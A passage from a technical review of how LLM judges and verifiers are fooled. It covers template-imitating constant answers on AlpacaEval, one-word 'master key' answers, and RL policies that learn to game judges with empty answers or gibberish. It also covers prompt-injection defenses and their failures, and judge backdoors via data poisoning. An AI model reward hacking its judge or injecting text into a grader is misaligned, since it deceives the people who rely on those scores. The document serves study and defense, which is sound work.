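Maintainers could try to defend a benchmark by keeping the judge's template secret, much as they hide the tests in a coding benchmark. Zheng, Pang and colleagues considered a case where maintainers publish only paraphrased versions and judge with a private original. They had ChatGPT rewrite the AlpacaEval template four times, ran the search on those versions, and tested the result on the official one. The null model still won 92.1% of the time, about three points less than when the search used the official template.

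This shows that keeping only the template's exact wording secret isn't enough. The rewritten templates reworded the instructions but kept the same layout, including the type of data record and the answer labels. The constant answer imitates that layout, so the cheater still had most of what they needed. A private template with a different structure, or one with random markers that change for every comparison, would be a stricter test. The experiment used Llama-3-8B as its judge, so the 92.1% isn't a result for the GPT-4 judge used for the leaderboard.

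The second defense was a filter based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to the probabilities a language model assigns. Strings of random-looking characters usually score high. The researchers used GPT-2, a small older model, to measure each answer in windows of 32 tokens, so that a short burst of gibberish would not disappear in the average. They set the threshold at the highest value among GPT-4 Turbo's reference answers, so none of those answers would be blocked.

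The handmade text passed the filter because it consists mostly of ordinary English and repeated punctuation, so its perplexity under GPT-2 was no higher than that of some legitimate answers. A stricter threshold might catch it but would also reject some of the reference answers. This kind of filter is better suited to the fragments that an automated search produces. Even if it caught all of those, a cheater could go back to the handmade text, which has a 76.8% win rate.

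### Imitation worked and praise did not

Other constant answers in the study did far worse than the winning text. ChatGPT wrote dozens meant to persuade the judge, for example by claiming to be accurate, complete and well organized, or by citing evaluation guidelines that supposedly favored them. The three with reported win rates scored 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.6%. A plain command to ignore the instructions and output the null model's label scored 0.0%.

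GPT-4 Turbo was fooled when the text made a command look as though it came from the template. It then failed to identify which answers it was supposed to compare, so its verdict did not mean it had rated the constant answer as good. Neither the praise nor a command that was clearly part of an answer worked.

This is a failure of separation, like a code submission that alters its grader because both run in the same process. Isolation could in principle fix it, though marking where the submitted text begins and ends may not work in practice. If the judge always identified those boundaries correctly, the constant answer would be an irrelevant block of punctuation and fake formatting next to a competent reply, and it should lose about as badly as the praise did.

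The failed praise does not show that GPT-4 Turbo was hard to persuade. The texts did not answer the question, and Zheng, Pang and colleagues note that human graders would also have given them no wins. The judge compared each one with a full answer from one of the best models of the time. Persuasion is more likely to matter when two answers are close in quality, or when an answer is wrong in a way that takes effort to notice. A constant text can't argue plausibly for a wrong solution, because it is the same for every problem.

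The structured text also had the advantage of an automated search that tried many variants and kept the ones that scored better, while ChatGPT wrote the praise without any feedback from the judge. A policy in reinforcement learning gets that kind of feedback too, on answers to the actual question.

The length experiments show better, though still imperfectly, how ordinary content affects this judge's verdicts. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for more detail raised its raw win rate from 50% to 64.3%, without any change to the model or any trick with the template. Some of the longer answers may have been better, and human annotators in AlpacaEval's data also preferred the longer of two answers 64% of the time, compared with 68% for a GPT-4 judge. Separating the answer from the judge's instructions would not change the judge's preference for length.

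### Later judges

No one seems to have published a rerun of the original constant answers on a judge released in 2025 or 2026. The closest test is in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026), which replaced students' answers to science questions with constant texts and had Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, grade them. Some texts were nearly empty, some contained claims about their own quality or instructions to mark them correct, and some imitated a scoring format. The judge rejected more than 90% in every group.

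That is a much better result than GPT-4 Turbo's on AlpacaEval, but the test was easier. The judge had a reference answer and grading guidelines, there was no competing answer to confuse with the submission, and Deng and colleagues left an automated search to future work. The same Qwen model did badly on another test of nearly empty answers, where *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recorded false-positive rates as high as 60–90% for a two-word opening phrase with no solution after it.

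In the study by Deng and colleagues, a judge given only the word "solution" sometimes filled in a correct justification from the reference answer and credited the student with it. In other cases, it treated claims of quality as the student's own commentary and gave partial credit. An error rate just under 10% may be tolerable in a classroom where a teacher reviews the marks, but less so in training.

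*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (Li, Xu et al., 2025) reports a broader test, with 15 kinds of attack and 13 models. The attacks modified deliberately poor answers, so most of them had some relevant content to build on. Judges were vulnerable both when rating single answers and when comparing pairs, and a judge's robustness varied a great deal with the wording of its template. Models built for reasoning had no consistent advantage. The study also covered a commercial judging service on Alibaba's cloud platform. Standard attacks had little effect on it, but optimized texts with long additions at the end raised its scores.

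Newer publications don't necessarily test newer judges. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (October 2026) reports attack success rates of 25% to 46% on GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were both more than two years old by then. No one has published a measurement of how often a current frontier model would mistake a fake template for a real one.

### What the maintainers changed

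Zheng submitted the null model to AlpacaEval as an ordinary leaderboard entry. In the GitHub discussion *Add NullModel to AlpacaEval* (2024), the maintainer Yann Dubois wrote that he would not normally accept such a submission but it had value as a warning. He asked for "adversarial" in the entry's name and a copy of the constant text in a file where people could find it. He merged the entry on October 23, 2024. No one in the discussion mentioned changing the template or the judge.

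The leaderboard was last updated soon afterward, on December 27, 2024, according to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, a vendor's reference page that describes the benchmark as of October 2026. The null model is still the highest entry, at 86.46%. In August 2025 the maintainers added an option to use GPT-4.1 as the judge, but scores from that judge are not comparable with the published ones. Arena-Hard-Auto moved to a second version in 2025. No public statement seems to link either change to the null models.

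Benchmark developers can test for this problem before they publish. *How AI Agents Cheat Benchmarks* summarizes a checklist from Berkeley researchers, which recommends running one agent that does nothing and another that attempts prompt injection, and treating any score above zero as a bug. AlpacaEval would probably have come close to passing the first check, since plain constant answers won less than 1% of the time. Only the second check, with an injection written for AlpacaEval's template, would have exposed the fault.

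## Empty answers learned in training against a judge

In reinforcement learning, a policy can learn to give answers as empty as the null models' without any attacker. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* began with a training run that failed in this way. Zhao, Liu and colleagues, from Tencent AI Lab, Princeton and the University of Virginia, were training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 30,000 questions, with the larger Qwen2.5-72B judging its answers. The answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. The policy had stopped solving the questions and wrote only the first words of a solution, such as "Solution" by itself.

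After training, the researchers gave the policy 5,000 other questions. It answered 94% of them with the same two-word opening phrase and another 3% with a sentence promising to work step by step. The judge marked about 90% of the answers correct, so the run looked like a great success from the reward alone. The problem was visible in the length of the answers and in a sharp rise in the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output has moved from the starting model's. The run included a penalty on this divergence, but its weight was small (0.01) and it did not prevent the collapse.

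Such openings are probably easy to find because many step-by-step solutions begin with one, so the policy only has to stop early.

### Ten master keys

Zhao and colleagues then checked whether other judges had the same fault. They use the term "master key" for a short, empty answer that a judge accepts as correct on many questions. Their ten keys were a blank space, three punctuation marks and six opening phrases, including the word for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each key as the whole answer to every question in five benchmarks, three in maths and two in general subjects.

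The judges saw the question, the key and the reference answer. The template for general-purpose models told the judge to answer only yes or no, and to answer no if the solution was unclear or incomplete. The table gives the false-positive rates for seven of the twelve judges. The last column is each judge's highest rate for any one key on any one benchmark.

| Judge | Average over keys and benchmarks (%) | Worst case (%) |
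|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6 | 95.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8 | 90.9 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6 | 31.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4 | 57.7 |
| General-Verifier, a small model built for checking answers | 9.7 | 87.0 |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 |

The averages hide large differences between benchmarks. GPT-4o accepted 21.5% of the keys on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, but only 3.6% on problems from AIME, a hard school competition. Claude Sonnet 4 did the opposite, accepting 4.7% on GSM8K and 28.2% on AIME. A developer who tested either judge on a single benchmark could easily have missed the problem.

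As with the null models, a judge's agreement with people did not predict how often the keys would fool it. On 500 ordinary answers, Qwen2.5-72B agreed with human graders almost as well as GPT-4o did, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88 against 0.90. But its average false-positive rate on the keys was more than four times GPT-4o's.

A list of banned phrases would not be enough to fix this. The researchers searched a large collection of sentences for ones similar in meaning to three of the keys. One of the matches fooled GPT-4o on 50% of the GSM8K questions.

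An answer that consists only of a master key is an extreme case. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifier errors, discusses a related test in which the false-positive rates of Qwen and Gemma judges fell from above 90% to at most 23% when the misleading string followed an actual wrong solution. The review treats the higher rates as an upper bound. That is fair for a judge grading ordinary answers, but the policy in the collapsed run had stopped writing solutions.

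### Judges that may solve the question themselves

A judge may accept a colon as the answer to a maths problem, even when it has the correct answer, because it is grading its own solution instead of the policy's. Zhao and colleagues noticed that Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes ignored the instruction to compare the two answers, and instead solved the problem itself and checked its own result against the reference. They suspect that other large judges do the same without writing it down. A judge that does this accepts whatever the policy wrote if its own answer matches the reference.

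This would help explain a strange pattern in the Qwen2.5 family. The models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had fairly low false-positive rates, but the rates rose again in the models with 32 and 72 billion, which are better at solving the problems. The smallest model had the lowest rate, but it barely agreed with human graders.

To test the idea, the researchers gave the judge the answer and the reference but not the question. They also had the judge reason step by step five times and took the majority verdict, a common way to improve judges. The table gives Qwen2.5-72B's average false-positive rate over the ten keys.

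| Benchmark | Standard template (%) | Question withheld (%) | Step by step, majority of five (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.6 | 0.0 | 95.5 |
| MATH | 78.7 | 2.8 | 81.0 |
| AIME | 54.0 | 0.0 | 38.1 |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4 | 4.9 | 5.3 |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3 | 50.1 | 34.5 |

Withholding the question almost eliminated the judge's errors in maths, as the hypothesis predicts. But on NaturalReasoning, a set of open questions from many fields, the judge still accepted half of the empty answers even with no question to solve, so those errors must have another cause. A judge also needs to see the question most when it is open, because two differently worded answers may be equivalent only in context. Zhao and colleagues recommend withholding the question for maths and urge caution elsewhere.

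Step-by-step judging did not reliably help. It improved Qwen2.5-72B on general subjects but made it slightly worse on GSM8K and MATH, and it raised Qwen2.5-7B's rate on GSM8K from 12.8% to 87.6%. That may be because a judge that reasons step by step has more opportunity to solve an easy problem itself. Two Llama judges mostly improved with it, so a developer would have to test it on each judge and type of question.

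*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a similar problem in a judge that can see the image a question is about. This judge gave credit to 15.1% of the responses that contained no final answer. The rate was 11.5% when a program checked the details that the judge extracted from the response. The judge probably worked out the answer from the image and filled it in for the policy, according to the paper.

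### Retraining the judge

Zhao and colleagues also trained judges to reject empty answers. They started with an existing set of 160,000 answers that a larger model had marked correct or incorrect. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a step-by-step solution, then kept only the first sentence, which usually just restates the task, and labeled it incorrect. None of the new examples matched the ten master keys, so the keys remained a fair test.

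A 7-billion-parameter judge trained on the combined data accepted the keys 0.1% of the time on average and 2.9% in the worst case. It agreed with human graders about as well as GPT-4o did. Agreement matters because a judge can also get a low false-positive rate by rejecting too many correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* cites one reward model that accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of correct ones.

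The truncated answers explain only part of the improvement. An earlier judge, trained from the same base model on only the original 160,000 examples, had already reduced the average from 12.6% to 1.1%, although its worst case was still 11.5%.

Retraining the judge can also prevent a collapse in training. Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, trained policies with GRPO against a 30-billion-parameter Qwen judge without showing them any misleading strings. Five of ten runs on MATH and three of ten on GSM8K collapsed into wrong answers that the judge accepted. None of the runs collapsed after the researchers retrained the judge to reject a varied collection of misleading strings. On about 10% of MATH questions, at least one string from their large collection still fooled the judge from Zhao and colleagues. Retraining reduces the number of master keys, but a judge that rejects ten known keys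 may accept others.

### A more accurate verifier that failed in training

A verifier can improve on an ordinary accuracy test and still become less suitable for training. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report that rule-based maths checkers almost never accept a wrong answer but reject about 14% of correct ones, for example when the policy gives an angle in degrees and the reference is in radians. The researchers therefore sent every rejected answer to a small language model for a second opinion. A policy trained this way averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 55.0% for one trained with the rules alone.

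They then fine-tuned the small model on about 20,000 verification examples. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had not accepted, its precision (the share of accepted answers that were correct) rose from 0.68 to 0.73, and its recall (the share of correct answers that it accepted) rose from 0.49 to 0.62. The policy nevertheless learned to fool the fine-tuned verifier by submitting either a single symbol, such as an opening bracket, or a long string of gibberish. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o, which the researchers used as an independent check, scored the answers lower and lower.

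One verdict in their logs shows how such an answer could pass. The reference answer was 0.3, and the policy had submitted a single symbol. In its written reasoning, the verifier copied the missing number from the reference, treated the symbol as a set containing it, and accepted the answer because it judged that set equivalent to the number.

The same verifier failed on two other datasets. On general science questions, the reward diverged from GPT-4o's scores after about 200 steps. The trained policy scored 35.9% on GPQA-Diamond, slightly below its 36.4% before training. A policy trained with the rules alone reached 41.4%.

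Another verifier, xVerify-3B-Ia, gives only a verdict, with no reasoning before it. Thirteen types of misleading answer fooled it 0.4% of the time on average, compared with 18.8% for the fine-tuned verifier. In training, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. It was also more accurate than the fine-tuned verifier on the fixed test set.

Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer has more chances to influence a verifier that writes out its reasoning, and that training a model only to separate right answers from wrong ones may teach it to ignore irrelevant features. The second explanation seems more likely to be the main one. Most judges in the master-key tests also gave only a yes or no, and Qwen2.5-72B still accepted two-thirds of the keys. The robust judges in both studies had been trained specifically to give verdicts. Omitting the reasoning from a general-purpose judge's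 output is therefore unlikely to be enough to make it robust.

Their experiments do not explain why the policy did not exploit the small model in training. That model was already easy to fool before fine-tuning, with an average rate of 12.3% on the thirteen types. Evidently, a judge's weaknesses alone do not determine what a policy will learn.

### Exposure

In November 2026, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, proposed a way to predict which weakness a policy will exploit first. GRPO can reinforce an empty answer only if the policy writes it and the judge accepts it. They therefore multiply the two rates by the number of answers in a training step, and call the result the pattern's exposure:

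$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per step, $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that follow the pattern, and FPR is the share of those answers that the judge accepts. In the experiments, each step had 32 questions with 8 answers each, so $N$ was 256.

Suppose the policy writes pattern A in 4% of its answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time. The judge then rewards an average of 256 × 0.04 × 0.60 = 6.1 such answers per step. If the policy writes pattern B in 1% of its answers and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, the average is 256 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 2.3. The policy should learn A first because A is rewarded more than twice as often, even though an audit of the judge alone would rank B as the more serious weakness.

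To test this, Lyu and colleagues needed to vary how often a policy wrote each pattern, but their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B, almost never wrote any of them on its own. The 14 patterns they examined, which included lone symbols, gibberish, openings and claims that the answer is correct, appeared only 19 times in 174,760 answers. So the researchers fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples, and they rotated these shares across three starting policies. The judges stayed the same, so a pattern's acceptance rate was constant while its frequency changed.

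The researchers measured every exposure before training, then ran GRPO for 300 steps with the judge as the only source of reward. For each pattern, they tracked the share of test answers that followed it and were wrong but still got the judge's approval. They counted the pattern as exploited if that share rose by at least five percentage points and was still up by at least that much at the next check.

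The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure, which is the judge's acceptance rate multiplied by how often the policy produced the pattern. That pattern had the highest acceptance rate in 6 of the 12 runs and the highest frequency in 2. In 5 runs, it ranked first on neither measure. Exposure also predicted timing fairly well, since doubling it roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began.

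The main runs were somewhat artificial because about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples were empty answers. In each of six more runs, the researchers used only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose the pairs so that exposure would disagree with one of the simpler measures, and exposure was right in all six runs.

It also partly solves the puzzle from Huang and colleagues. When Lyu and colleagues tested both versions of that verifier, the fine-tuned one accepted a lone bracket as an answer on 63% of problems and the original on 13%. When the same three starting policies were trained on the same hard questions, all three exploited the fine-tuned version and one exploited the original.

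### Why hard questions matter

The experiments used two sets of questions. The policy solved the hard ones in one or two of eight attempts and the easy ones in five to seven. It exploited the judge in 12 of the 21 runs that combined seeded patterns with hard questions and in none of the 12 runs that combined them with easy questions, even though the judges accepted the patterns equally often in both sets.

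The reason is GRPO's group-relative advantage. If the judge accepts a share $q$ of the answers in a group of eight, each accepted answer gets the advantage

$$A = \sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

On a hard question, an empty answer may be the only one of the eight that the judge accepts, which gives it an advantage of +2.47. On an easy question, the judge might accept it along with five correct solutions. All six then get +0.54, so training reinforces the correct solutions just as much as the empty answer. In the actual runs, the average advantage of an accepted pattern was about 2.6 times as high on hard questions as on easy ones.

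Because of the group average, a pattern also becomes more common only if the judge accepts it more often than the policy's other answers. On easy questions, the judges accepted 61% to 67% of all answers early in training, so a pattern with a 60% acceptance rate would have become less common on average. On hard questions, where they accepted only 19% to 23%, the same pattern would have been accepted much more often than the rest. This explains why some patterns with an exposure as high as 9.4 never spread on easy questions.

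Some developers leave out the division by the standard deviation, which would shrink the advantages but not close the gap. Lyu and colleagues calculate that an accepted pattern would still get an advantage of about 0.8 on hard questions and less than 0.4 on easy ones. Their hard and easy questions came from different mixes of datasets, which might explain part of the difference. Still, the result is a problem for developers, who want to train on questions that the policy can't yet solve reliably.

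### Blocking a pattern moves the problem

A developer who discovers an exploited pattern can write a rule to reject it. Lyu and colleagues simulated this by repeating four runs with one pattern blocked. In two runs, they blocked the pattern that the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same pattern as it had in the original run. In the other two, they blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited first, and the policy switched to a different one after a delay of only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other.

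Exposure correctly predicted the first exploited pattern in three of the four runs. In the fourth, the judge accepted the predicted pattern 30% of the time and the policy's other answers 26% of the time, so the pattern had almost no advantage and never spread.

Exposure predicts only the first exploit. Once one pattern makes up most of each group, the group average rises toward that pattern's acceptance rate. Another pattern that the judge accepts more often can then replace it, if the policy still writes that other pattern occasionally. This happened in several runs, so a weakness with low exposure at the start may still be exploited later.

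The evidence comes from one small policy trained for 300 steps on maths problems with whole-number answers. The patterns were already known, and the policy exploited none of them without seeding. Larger models may write empty answers more often, or find patterns that the researchers' detectors would miss. The experiments also do not cover judges that score open-ended answers with rubrics, which policies learn to exploit too.

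The study includes some of the few published figures for judges released in 2026. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the judge in *MatrixReward*, accepted a lone opening bracket on 84.7% of 471 maths problems, a two-word opening on 3.2%, and almost nothing else. Qwen3.8-27B, tested with the same template, accepted the two-word opening on 1.5% and never accepted the bracket. Newer judges can therefore be much more robust than those of 2024, but one that rejects nearly every known pattern can still have a serious weakness.

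The template also matters. Neither of these judges saw the question, and withholding it had almost eliminated false positives in maths for Zhao and colleagues. In their no-question test, the older Qwen2.5-7B accepted the two-word opening on 12.1% of MATH problems, but it did so on 86% of problems with the no-question template that Lyu and colleagues used. The problems also differed, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too large for a developer to rely on withholding the question without testing the exact template.

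### Changing the training instead of the judge

Another approach is to leave the judge alone and make the policy less likely to find its errors. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) argue that a judge's errors often form narrow peaks in the reward. Similar answers should have similar quality. If a small change in formatting makes the score jump, the judge is probably wrong. They therefore subtract a penalty for steepness from the reward that training maximizes:

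$$\max_{\phi}\; J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla_{\phi} J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

Here $\phi$ is the policy's parameters, $J$ is its average reward from the judge, and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The squared gradient norm measures how steeply $J$ changes with small changes in $\phi$. Unlike the usual KL penalty, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, this penalty allows the policy to move far away but steers it toward regions where the reward is flat.

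In one experiment, two small Qwen2.5 policies were trained on GSM8K. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that could see the correct answer scored each response from 1 to 5. Without a penalty, the smaller policy learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The table gives the policies' true accuracy on test questions.

| Training method | 0.5B policy (%) | 1.5B policy (%) |
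|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| Judge, no penalty | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| Judge, KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Judge, gradient regularization | 41.0 | 67.8 |
| Rule-based reward, no penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 |

The larger policy nearly lost its ability to solve the problems when it trained against the judge without a penalty. Gradient regularization prevented this and beat the KL penalty for both policies. But a simple program that checked the final answer gave better results than the judge with regularization, so the method only partly made up for the weak judge. The results for the larger policy come from single runs.

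The gradient norm could also serve as a warning. It rose as the smaller policy began to exploit the judge in the unregularized runs, and a developer can measure it without knowing the correct answers.

The method depends on errors being narrow peaks in the reward, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favor a wrong answer if the reward around it is flat. They did not see this in their experiments, but master keys might be such a case for some judges. Llama-3-70B accepted most of the ten keys on most questions, so swapping one key for another would hardly change the reward, and a penalty on steepness would do little to steer the policy away from them.

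## Separating the judge's instructions from the answer it grades

In prompt injection, the answer contains text that the judge treats as instructions or as part of its template. The constant answers that won on AlpacaEval 2.0 worked this way. Any application where a language model reads text from strangers has the same weakness, so researchers developed most defenses for assistants that process e-mails and web pages. They have tested only some of these defenses on judges.

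### Why a judge can obey the text it grades

The judge receives the filled template as one string, which a tokenizer splits into tokens. The model looks up a fixed vector (a list of numbers) for each token. A word has the same vector in the rubric as in the answer, so the model can tell rubric text from answer text only by position and context. In each layer, every token can draw on all the tokens before it. The judge writes its verdict using the next-token probabilities from the last layer.

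Call the template's text before the answer $t_1$, the answer $a$, and the text after it $t_2$. The probability of a verdict $v$ is then

$$P(v \mid t_1 \oplus a \oplus t_2)$$

where $\oplus$ means joining two strings. The model receives only the joined string, with no record of where $a$ began or ended. If the answer contains a good imitation of the template's formatting, there is more than one plausible way to divide the string, and the judge may choose the wrong one.

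A judge may obey an instruction inside the answer even when it correctly identifies where the answer begins and ends. Chat models learn to follow instructions from examples in which the instructions appear in many forms and places, and the standard architecture doesn't restrict which tokens can act as instructions. A defense therefore has to make clear which text is the answer and also stop the judge from following instructions in it.

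### The comparison with SQL injection

Websites had a similar problem with SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Early web applications pasted a visitor's input, such as a surname, into an SQL command. A visitor who typed SQL syntax instead of a surname could read or change the whole database. Parameterized queries largely solved this. The application sends the database a command with an empty slot, and the database parses the command before the input fills the slot, so the input can't change the command.

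A judge template also has slots, but prompt injection may never have a complete fix, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, concluded in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A fix for SQL injection can enforce the difference between instructions and data because a database already handles them differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. Marking some text as data, or training the model to give it less authority, adds a distinction that the model does not inherently make. David C worries that developers who think of prompt injection as a kind of SQL injection will expect a complete fix.

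The article suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", a program that a less privileged user tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Developers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy but can't fully fix a language model, so they should limit what a successful attack can do. For example, a model reading an e-mail from a stranger should have only the stranger's privileges.

This advice is hard to apply to a judge. A developer can take away the judge's tools and network access, but the judge still has to give a verdict, which is what the attacker wants to change. If the judge had only the privileges of the policy whose answer it reads, it would have no authority to grade. David C adds that a language model may be the wrong choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

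### Warnings, markers and roles

The simplest defense is a sentence in the template telling the judge to treat the answer as material to grade and ignore any instructions in it. This is easy to add and requires no new model. But the warning is in the same string as the answer, so text in the answer can compete with it. Every judge in *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) received such a warning, yet one small judge, Qwen3.5-4B, still reversed 77.3% of its correct verdicts when the wrong answer ended with a short note to the evaluator.

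Li, Xu and colleagues found that the rest of the template also affects robustness. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, reports a difference of up to 40 percentage points. Developers should therefore retest the template against injections after any change.

A second measure is to put markers around the answer. Fixed markers, such as quotation marks or a pair of tags, can help, but an answer can include a copy of the closing marker, followed by text that looks like part of the template. To prevent this, the program can generate a long random marker for each judgment after the policy has written its answer. The policy can't copy a marker that doesn't exist yet, and it can't learn the marker in training because each judgment uses a different one. This should make attacks like the AlpacaEval one much harder, since they depend on imitating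 the end of the answer field. Random markers don't stop commands that stay inside them, unless the judge has also learned to ignore commands there.

Microsoft researchers tested stronger forms of marking, which David C cites as making injection harder. In one, a special character replaces every space in the untrusted text, so the marking runs throughout the text and not only at its ends. This suits an assistant summarizing a web page, but is less suitable for a judge grading the layout of a poem or the indentation of a program, because it changes the spacing the judge has to grade.

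Chat models also have built-in roles. The developer's instructions go into a system message and other text into a user message, with reserved tokens separating them. If the software encodes the answer strictly as ordinary text, the answer can contain characters that look like those tokens but not the tokens themselves. This is the closest that prompts come to a parameterized query, but it protects only the formatting. The model still has to learn what authority each role has.

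Subramanian's generative judges received their rubric in the system message and the answers in the user message. Even with these separate roles and a warning, Qwen3.5-4B reversed 42.8% of its correct verdicts when the wrong answer ended with text imitating a system message.

### Training the model to respect the boundary

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models on an instruction hierarchy. System messages rank above user messages, and user messages rank above the output of tools such as a web search. The training examples include lower-ranked instructions that conflict with higher-ranked ones, and the model learns to answer as if it had never seen the conflicting instruction. For a judge, the rubric should go in the system message and the answer in a tool output. Putting the answer in the user message gives it more authority than it needs, since models are trained to do what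 users ask.

The hierarchy settles conflicts between instructions, but an injection can also be a false statement. Subramanian's note to the evaluator contained both a false statement that someone had already checked the answer against a reference solution and an instruction on how to rate it. A judge that refused the instruction could still believe the statement.

StruQ, developed by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, separates prompts and data into distinct channels (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025, *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*). A program puts the instruction and the data into separate fields marked by reserved tokens, and removes any copies of those tokens from the data. The developer then fine-tunes the model on examples in this format. Some examples have an extra instruction in the data field, and their target output answers only the real instruction.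 The model learns to decide which instruction to follow by its field rather than its wording. In its developers' tests, StruQ stopped nearly all handwritten injections, but texts optimized against the model still succeeded fairly often.

Its successor, SecAlign, uses preference training. Each input with an injected instruction is paired with two responses, one that follows the real instruction and one that follows the injected one, and training raises the probability of the first relative to the second. StruQ's training only makes the right response more likely, while SecAlign's also makes the wrong one less likely. SecAlign resisted optimized texts better than StruQ did. Meta later released open models trained in a similar way.

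All these methods leave the tokens unchanged, whereas ASIDE changes how the model represents them. It rotates the vector of every token in the data by a fixed amount before the first layer, so the same word has one vector in an instruction and another in the data. Each token then carries its own label, and the model doesn't have to track which side of a marker it is on. But the model still has to learn from examples what the rotation means, and nothing prevents a later layer from acting on a rotated instruction, whereas a database's parser would prevent the equivalent. ASIDE also requires access to the model's internals, so developers who use a judge through a commercial API can't add it.

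Researchers have usually broken published defenses when they designed attacks specifically for them, including many defenses whose developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

The training examples also don't match a judge's task well. In a typical example, the data is a document and the injected instruction is unrelated to the task, so a model can ignore the instruction and still do the task. A judge has to read every sentence of the answer closely, and some answers legitimately contain instructions, such as a recipe or an explanation of how prompt injection works. The judge has to assess whether those instructions are good without following them, which is harder than ignoring them.

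### Detectors and specially trained judges

A detector reads the answer before the judge does and rejects or flags it if it seems to contain an injection. The judge needs no changes. David C advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, since an attacker can always rephrase a command. A trained classifier generalizes better but still makes errors. *CourtGuard* (2025) notes that Lakera Guard, a commercial detector, scored about 92.5% on its own maker's benchmark. At that rate, it would misclassify about 19 answers in a training step with 256, although ordinary answers may be easier to classify than a benchmark built to be difficult.

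Perplexity filters, which flag improbable text, catch some optimized strings. In one study covered by the survey, such a filter had F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.82 at detecting short phrases that raised a judge's scores. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. In known-answer detection, a model is told to repeat a secret word and then given the suspect text. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text has probably diverted it from that instruction. Al Masoud and colleagues report that both methods missed at least 70% of the texts from JudgeDeceiver, an attack that optimizes its injection against a judge.

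The text being checked can also fool a detector based on a language model. The survey describes an attack on judges that check text for harmful content. Inserting emoji into words changed how the tokenizer split them, and the share of unsafe text that one judge, ShieldLM, detected fell from 71.9% to 3.5%. An injection detector that reads tokens could have the same weakness, although ShieldLM is not one.

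A developer can also train the judge to give the correct verdict on answers that contain injections, rather than add a detector. Retraining worked well against empty answers, although other strings still fooled the retrained judges. Lyu and colleagues' audit found encouraging results for verifiers trained specifically to compare answers. It tested 14 patterns, including orders to the grader, planted verdicts and fake system messages. The small verifier xVerify-0.5B-I accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a general maths model three times its size, accepted the fake system message on 30%.

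Custom training also makes the training data a target. Al Masoud and colleagues describe a study in which poisoning 1% of a judge's training data tripled the attacker's score. The judge learned to give high marks to any text with a hidden trigger, such as a rare word. Separating the instructions from the answer would not help, because the fault is in the judge's weights.

### A fixed set of verdicts

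A developer can also limit the judge to a few outputs, such as "A" or "B", and give it no tools. An injection then can't make it reveal the rubric, run a command or return a malformed score that the parser misreads. But it can still make the judge pick the verdict the attacker wants, because that verdict is one of the permitted outputs.

*Investigating the Vulnerability of LLM-as-a-Judge Architectures to Prompt-Injection Attacks* (Maloyan, Ashinov and Namiot, 2025) tested two kinds of optimized text on two judges with 3 billion parameters. The first was designed to change both the verdict and the judge's written reasons, so that the reasons used more positive words about the target answer and fewer negative ones. It flipped 15% to 17% of the verdicts. The second was optimized only to change the verdict, and it flipped 31% to 32%. Removing the written reasons would therefore not have stopped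 the stronger attack.

Subramanian's study gives more direct evidence. It covers 14 decision models, which read a text and return probabilities for a fixed list of options without generating text. The note to the evaluator reversed none of DReX-Max's correct verdicts but 49.0% of Mercury-Decide's, although both models had the same restricted output. It also reversed 23.3% of the correct verdicts from Jev 1.14, a model from the company that introduced this type of model.

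Asking more specific questions usually helped. When the models judged each response separately against a list of yes-or-no questions, Jev's rate fell to 4.9% and Mercury-Decide's to 19.8%. But the rate for one vulnerable model, Span-02, rose slightly, and DReX-Max's rate for the fake system message rose from 5.1% to 21.7%. A developer would have to test each combination of model and questions.

### Attack success rates on older judges

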